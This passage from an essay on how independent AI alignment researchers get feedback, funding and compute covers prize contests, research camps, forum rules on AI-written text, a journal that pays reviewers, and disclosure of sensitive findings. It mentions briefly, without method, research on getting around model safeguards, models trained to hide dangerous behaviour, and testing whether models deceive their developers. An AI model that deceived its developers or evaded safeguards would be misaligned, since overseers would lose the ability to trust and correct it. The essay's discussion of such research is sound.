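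ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 entries $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, but more than a quarter of the entries won money, and entrants could learn which counterexample defeated their idea. If each entry took an hour to read, one person would have needed about five weeks to read them all. ARC could manage this because every entry addressed the same question and many failed in similar ways.

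Comparing the two contests suggests that outsiders do better with a precise problem and a known standard for what counts as failure than with a general invitation to send good work. But the contests also differed in money, publicity and timing, which could explain some of the difference in results.

### Shared tools for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Neel Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team to work independently, became frustrated with the public tools, and in 2022 began the software library now called TransformerLens. Researchers can use it to load an openly available model, record the numbers the model computes at each layer, change some of them and see how the output changes.

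The library saved other people from writing this code and gave them a project they could contribute improvements to. Joseph Bloom, another independent researcher, maintained it for a time. In 2024 he released a set of tools for breaking GPT-2's internal activity into more interpretable pieces, and started a library for training more such tools. He later joined the UK AI Security Institute, and Nanda went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

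These two careers resemble the usual path in open-source software, from useful contributions to responsibility and then often to a job. But both men were unusually good programmers, and nobody has counted the contributors who remained unknown. Maintainers of a library also have little reason to judge whether someone's experiment addresses an interesting question. According to Transformer, established language researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream conferences. Good software can help newcomers reinvent those methods faster.

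### AI Safety Camp's project teams

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, has taken a different approach to the shortage of mentors by letting relatively unknown people lead projects. In its part-time online format, prospective leaders write plans explaining how their projects could reduce the risk from AI. The organisers help with the plans and reject any whose reasoning does not make sense. Other people apply to join the teams, and leaders must do part of the research themselves.

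Like EleutherAI's early projects, this gives a beginner colleagues who need the work to succeed. It also takes very little of senior researchers' time. A former participant guessed in early 2024 that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, though he thought MATS had helped him more.

The camp was then short of money, and people argued about whether it deserved funding. Critics doubted the quality of its research and selection, and pointed to a list of only eight papers. The organisers replied that the camp mainly existed to train people, and counted about 50 outputs, including forum posts. Four of the six people on the interpretability team at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for deception, had attended a camp. One participant in the previous camp regretted joining.

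The organisers commissioned an outside evaluation, but one of the people involved had attended early camps, and they advised readers to allow for that. Alumni who succeeded might also have done so without the camp. The camp seems a worthwhile way to find collaborators and try out research, but a team of beginners can share the same misconception, so an expert still needs to look at the team's plan early.

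People who want closer supervision face more competition. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists other funded or free programmes for outsiders, most of which don't require a doctorate. Many winter cohorts had closed by October, according to the map.

### Newcomers and AI-written posts on the forums

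LessWrong's moderators read a new user's first submissions before publishing them. LessWrong revised its rules on AI-written text in 2026. The old guideline asked authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators admitted that this had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

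Authors may now include text that an AI wrote or substantially revised if they put it in a marked block. Lightly edited text, computer code and ideas found with a model's help do not need marking. Software rejects posts that score too highly on an AI-text detector, whoever wrote them. A new user's post is still unlikely to be approved if it consists largely of marked blocks.

The moderators' main reason is that readers want to know what the author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, it doesn't help to learn that a model chose the wording. A commenter added that writing something yourself is evidence of effort, which AI assistance mostly removes. That evidence also helps readers spend less time on posts whose authors have not thought them through.

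Nanda objected that he often dictated a draft, had a model tidy it and then edited the result, and that the rule might have labelled several of his popular posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that all four posts he linked scored zero on their detector and that they hadn't meant the rule to cover this kind of editing. They also offered to check doubtful cases before publication. Nanda could clear this up in a few public comments, but a newcomer who gets an automatic rejection may not know that it's worth asking.

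On the EA Forum, which the effective altruism community uses, moderators look more at the quality of the finished post. In one of their examples, a user has a model turn bullet points into a post and publishes it unedited. If the post is bad, the moderators move it to the user's personal blog, where fewer people will see it. This makes it easier for people who think well but write poorly to take part, but it gives the moderators more to read.

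Neither policy provides expert criticism. Authors are more likely to get useful comments if they put a specific question to people who have written about it.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

The Alignment Journal is the most direct attempt so far to pay for expert attention to foundational work. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that anyone could submit. It has eight senior editors and seven advisers, most of them at universities, companies or research institutes.

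Before launch, the Alignment Journal proposed paying roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. One possible scale was $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the reviewer finished ahead of a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. One reviewer would get another $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers.

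The organisers had already tried a cheaper version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at a planned cost of about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies, a stage that a first reader in the same office would handle in conversation. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, so the trial did not show whether paying reviewers improved the reviews.

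Paying reviewers could get independent researchers a careful reading without their having to know anyone, and those with enough expertise could earn money by reviewing. One $600 review a month comes to $7,200 a year, about the size of BlueDot's average grant. Government employees and some foreign students cannot accept the payments, so the journal planned to let them choose a charity to receive the money.

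The Alignment Journal covers only part of the field. Submissions should make claims that would still matter if a particular model or benchmark disappeared. The journal accepts theorems, failed attempts at formalisation if the author can explain why they failed, and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". It rejects without review most benchmark papers, most position essays, and interpretability findings that make no broader claim. When someone asked in MacKinlay and Riedel's announcement thread whether it would publish very speculative philosophy, a team member replied that seeming even slightly soft could damage a new technical journal, but that there was no point in excluding the work that mattered.

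Some of the rules could disadvantage outsiders. Authors must normally post a preprint first, although the journal makes exceptions for papers the appropriate server does not accept. That matters for conceptual papers because arXiv restricts position papers in computer science. The plan also lets reviewers see who wrote a paper, so a missing affiliation may influence them. If the journal rejects a paper, the author can publish the review discussion, with the reviewers' names still hidden.

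One commenter suggested that authors pay a deposit, which reviewers would keep if they rejected the paper as worthless. When a team member pointed out that universities might find this hard to handle, the commenter proposed asking only independent researchers for deposits. The journal's plans don't include this. Requiring deposits only from independent researchers would charge the people least able to pay, and university researchers can submit bad work too.

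It is too early to say whether the journal works. The four papers on its website needed nine reviewers in total and had three. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* had none, while the conceptual review of 23 methods had two of the three it needed. We can learn little from four papers about which kind of work finds reviewers more easily, but the vacancies show that advertising payment does not fill every position at once. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a journal in another field that pays $100 a review and has attracted more than 500 reviewers but published only 50 papers. The journal's founders found it harder to persuade authors to risk publishing in a new journal than to recruit reviewers.

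### Findings that are unsafe to publish

Most of the older exchanges concerned harmless work, whereas an alignment researcher may learn how to get around a model's safeguards or train a model to hide dangerous behaviour. Keeping such a finding secret is especially hard on independent researchers, who may then have no readers at all. In contrast, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided in 2018 to keep most new research private by default, its staff could still show their work to one another.

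One solution, taken from software projects, is for a researcher to send the details privately to the company whose model is affected, agree on a publication date and later release an account without the dangerous parts. Some AI companies pay for reports of serious ways around their safeguards. Private reporting works less well for a general method that affects every developer, and a company may want to keep an embarrassing result private.

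Physicists tried another solution in 1940, when research on nuclear fission had become militarily sensitive. American journals sent relevant papers to a committee, which could delay publication while preserving the date of receipt, so authors could still get credit later. An alignment journal or funder could keep a small group of trusted readers for the same purpose. Authors would need some assurance of a reply, and the readers would need time set aside for reviewing. For most formal and conceptual work, the danger is small enough that ordinary publication is better.

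### Closed models and the price of computing

Outsiders cannot examine the internals of the leading commercial models, whereas seventeenth-century correspondents could all do calculations on the same numbers. Krueger told the publication Transformer that many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry. This is partly mistaken, since some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

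How much this matters depends on the research question. Anyone with an account can test how a commercial model behaves, and Betley and colleagues used a training service that OpenAI sold to ordinary customers. Interpretability researchers can study models with downloadable weights, and they can follow training through Pythia's saved snapshots. Testing whether an unreleased model deceives its developers requires those developers' cooperation, so an unaffiliated researcher is usually better off choosing a question about models in general.

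The same choice affects the cost. Suppose that the 6,000 training examples in an emergent-misalignment experiment contain 300 tokens each. One pass through them with a half-billion-parameter model takes about

6 × (5 × 10⁸) × (1.8 × 10⁶) = 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The gaming card that would have needed about 15 years to train GPT-J could do this in three minutes, if it ran at full speed. A model with 32 billion parameters would take a little over three hours of arithmetic and need a card with much more memory, which researchers can rent. Repeating the experiment and testing the results would multiply these times, but a small grant could still cover the cost.

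Training a large model from scratch is still a job for institutions. For work between these extremes, there are bigger grants. The Alignment Project, an international programme led by the UK AI Security Institute, offers up to £1 million in funding and up to £5 million in computing, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). A researcher who needs that much will generally also need engineers, and is more likely to get both by joining a team.

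### Pressure of time

Heegner's proof went more than ten years without a proper reading and was still correct, but an experiment on an AI model may lose much of its relevance within months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, compared with three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of ARC said that people who expect AI to match human abilities within two years may not want to spend time writing at all.

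This is a good reason to avoid slow venues, but not to avoid criticism. If a flaw in an experiment's design would make its result useless, an hour with a critical reader in the first week can save the rest of the time spent on it. Researchers can circulate a two-page plan before running anything, as kernel developers do with a design, and post the preprint before formal review. MacKinlay and Riedel hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but do not expect to manage this at first.

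Theorems and conceptual arguments also stay useful longer than results about one model, so they may be a better choice for a lone researcher who cannot work as fast as a company's staff.

### How far AI models help someone working alone

AI now does much of what an independent researcher once needed a collaborator for, but it helps with some of the three kinds of work more than others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI, because an agent can already design and run one. He groups benchmark design with conceptual work, because someone has to decide what a test should measure. A researcher with an agent can therefore run many more experiments without getting better at choosing them.

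In formal theory, a model can propose proofs and Lean can check them, so the remaining difficulty is choosing definitions that fit real AI systems. A person who cannot tell whether a theorem describes a real system may now produce many irrelevant theorems quickly.

Models can also search for objections to a conceptual argument, suggest relevant earlier work and point out where a term changes its meaning. This is useful before an author sends a draft to a busy expert. But no test or proof assistant will show which objections are sound, and agreement among several models may only mean that they share a mistake. In alignment, the author may also be asking a model whether systems like itself can be trusted.

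The Alignment Journal plans to use AI criticism without letting it replace the reviewers' judgement. It expects a specialised AI report to cost $30 to $50, far less than a human review. It intends to show reviewers the AI report only after they have submitted their own first reports, so that it does not steer their initial reading. Authors can likewise write down what they think is weakest in their argument before asking a model.
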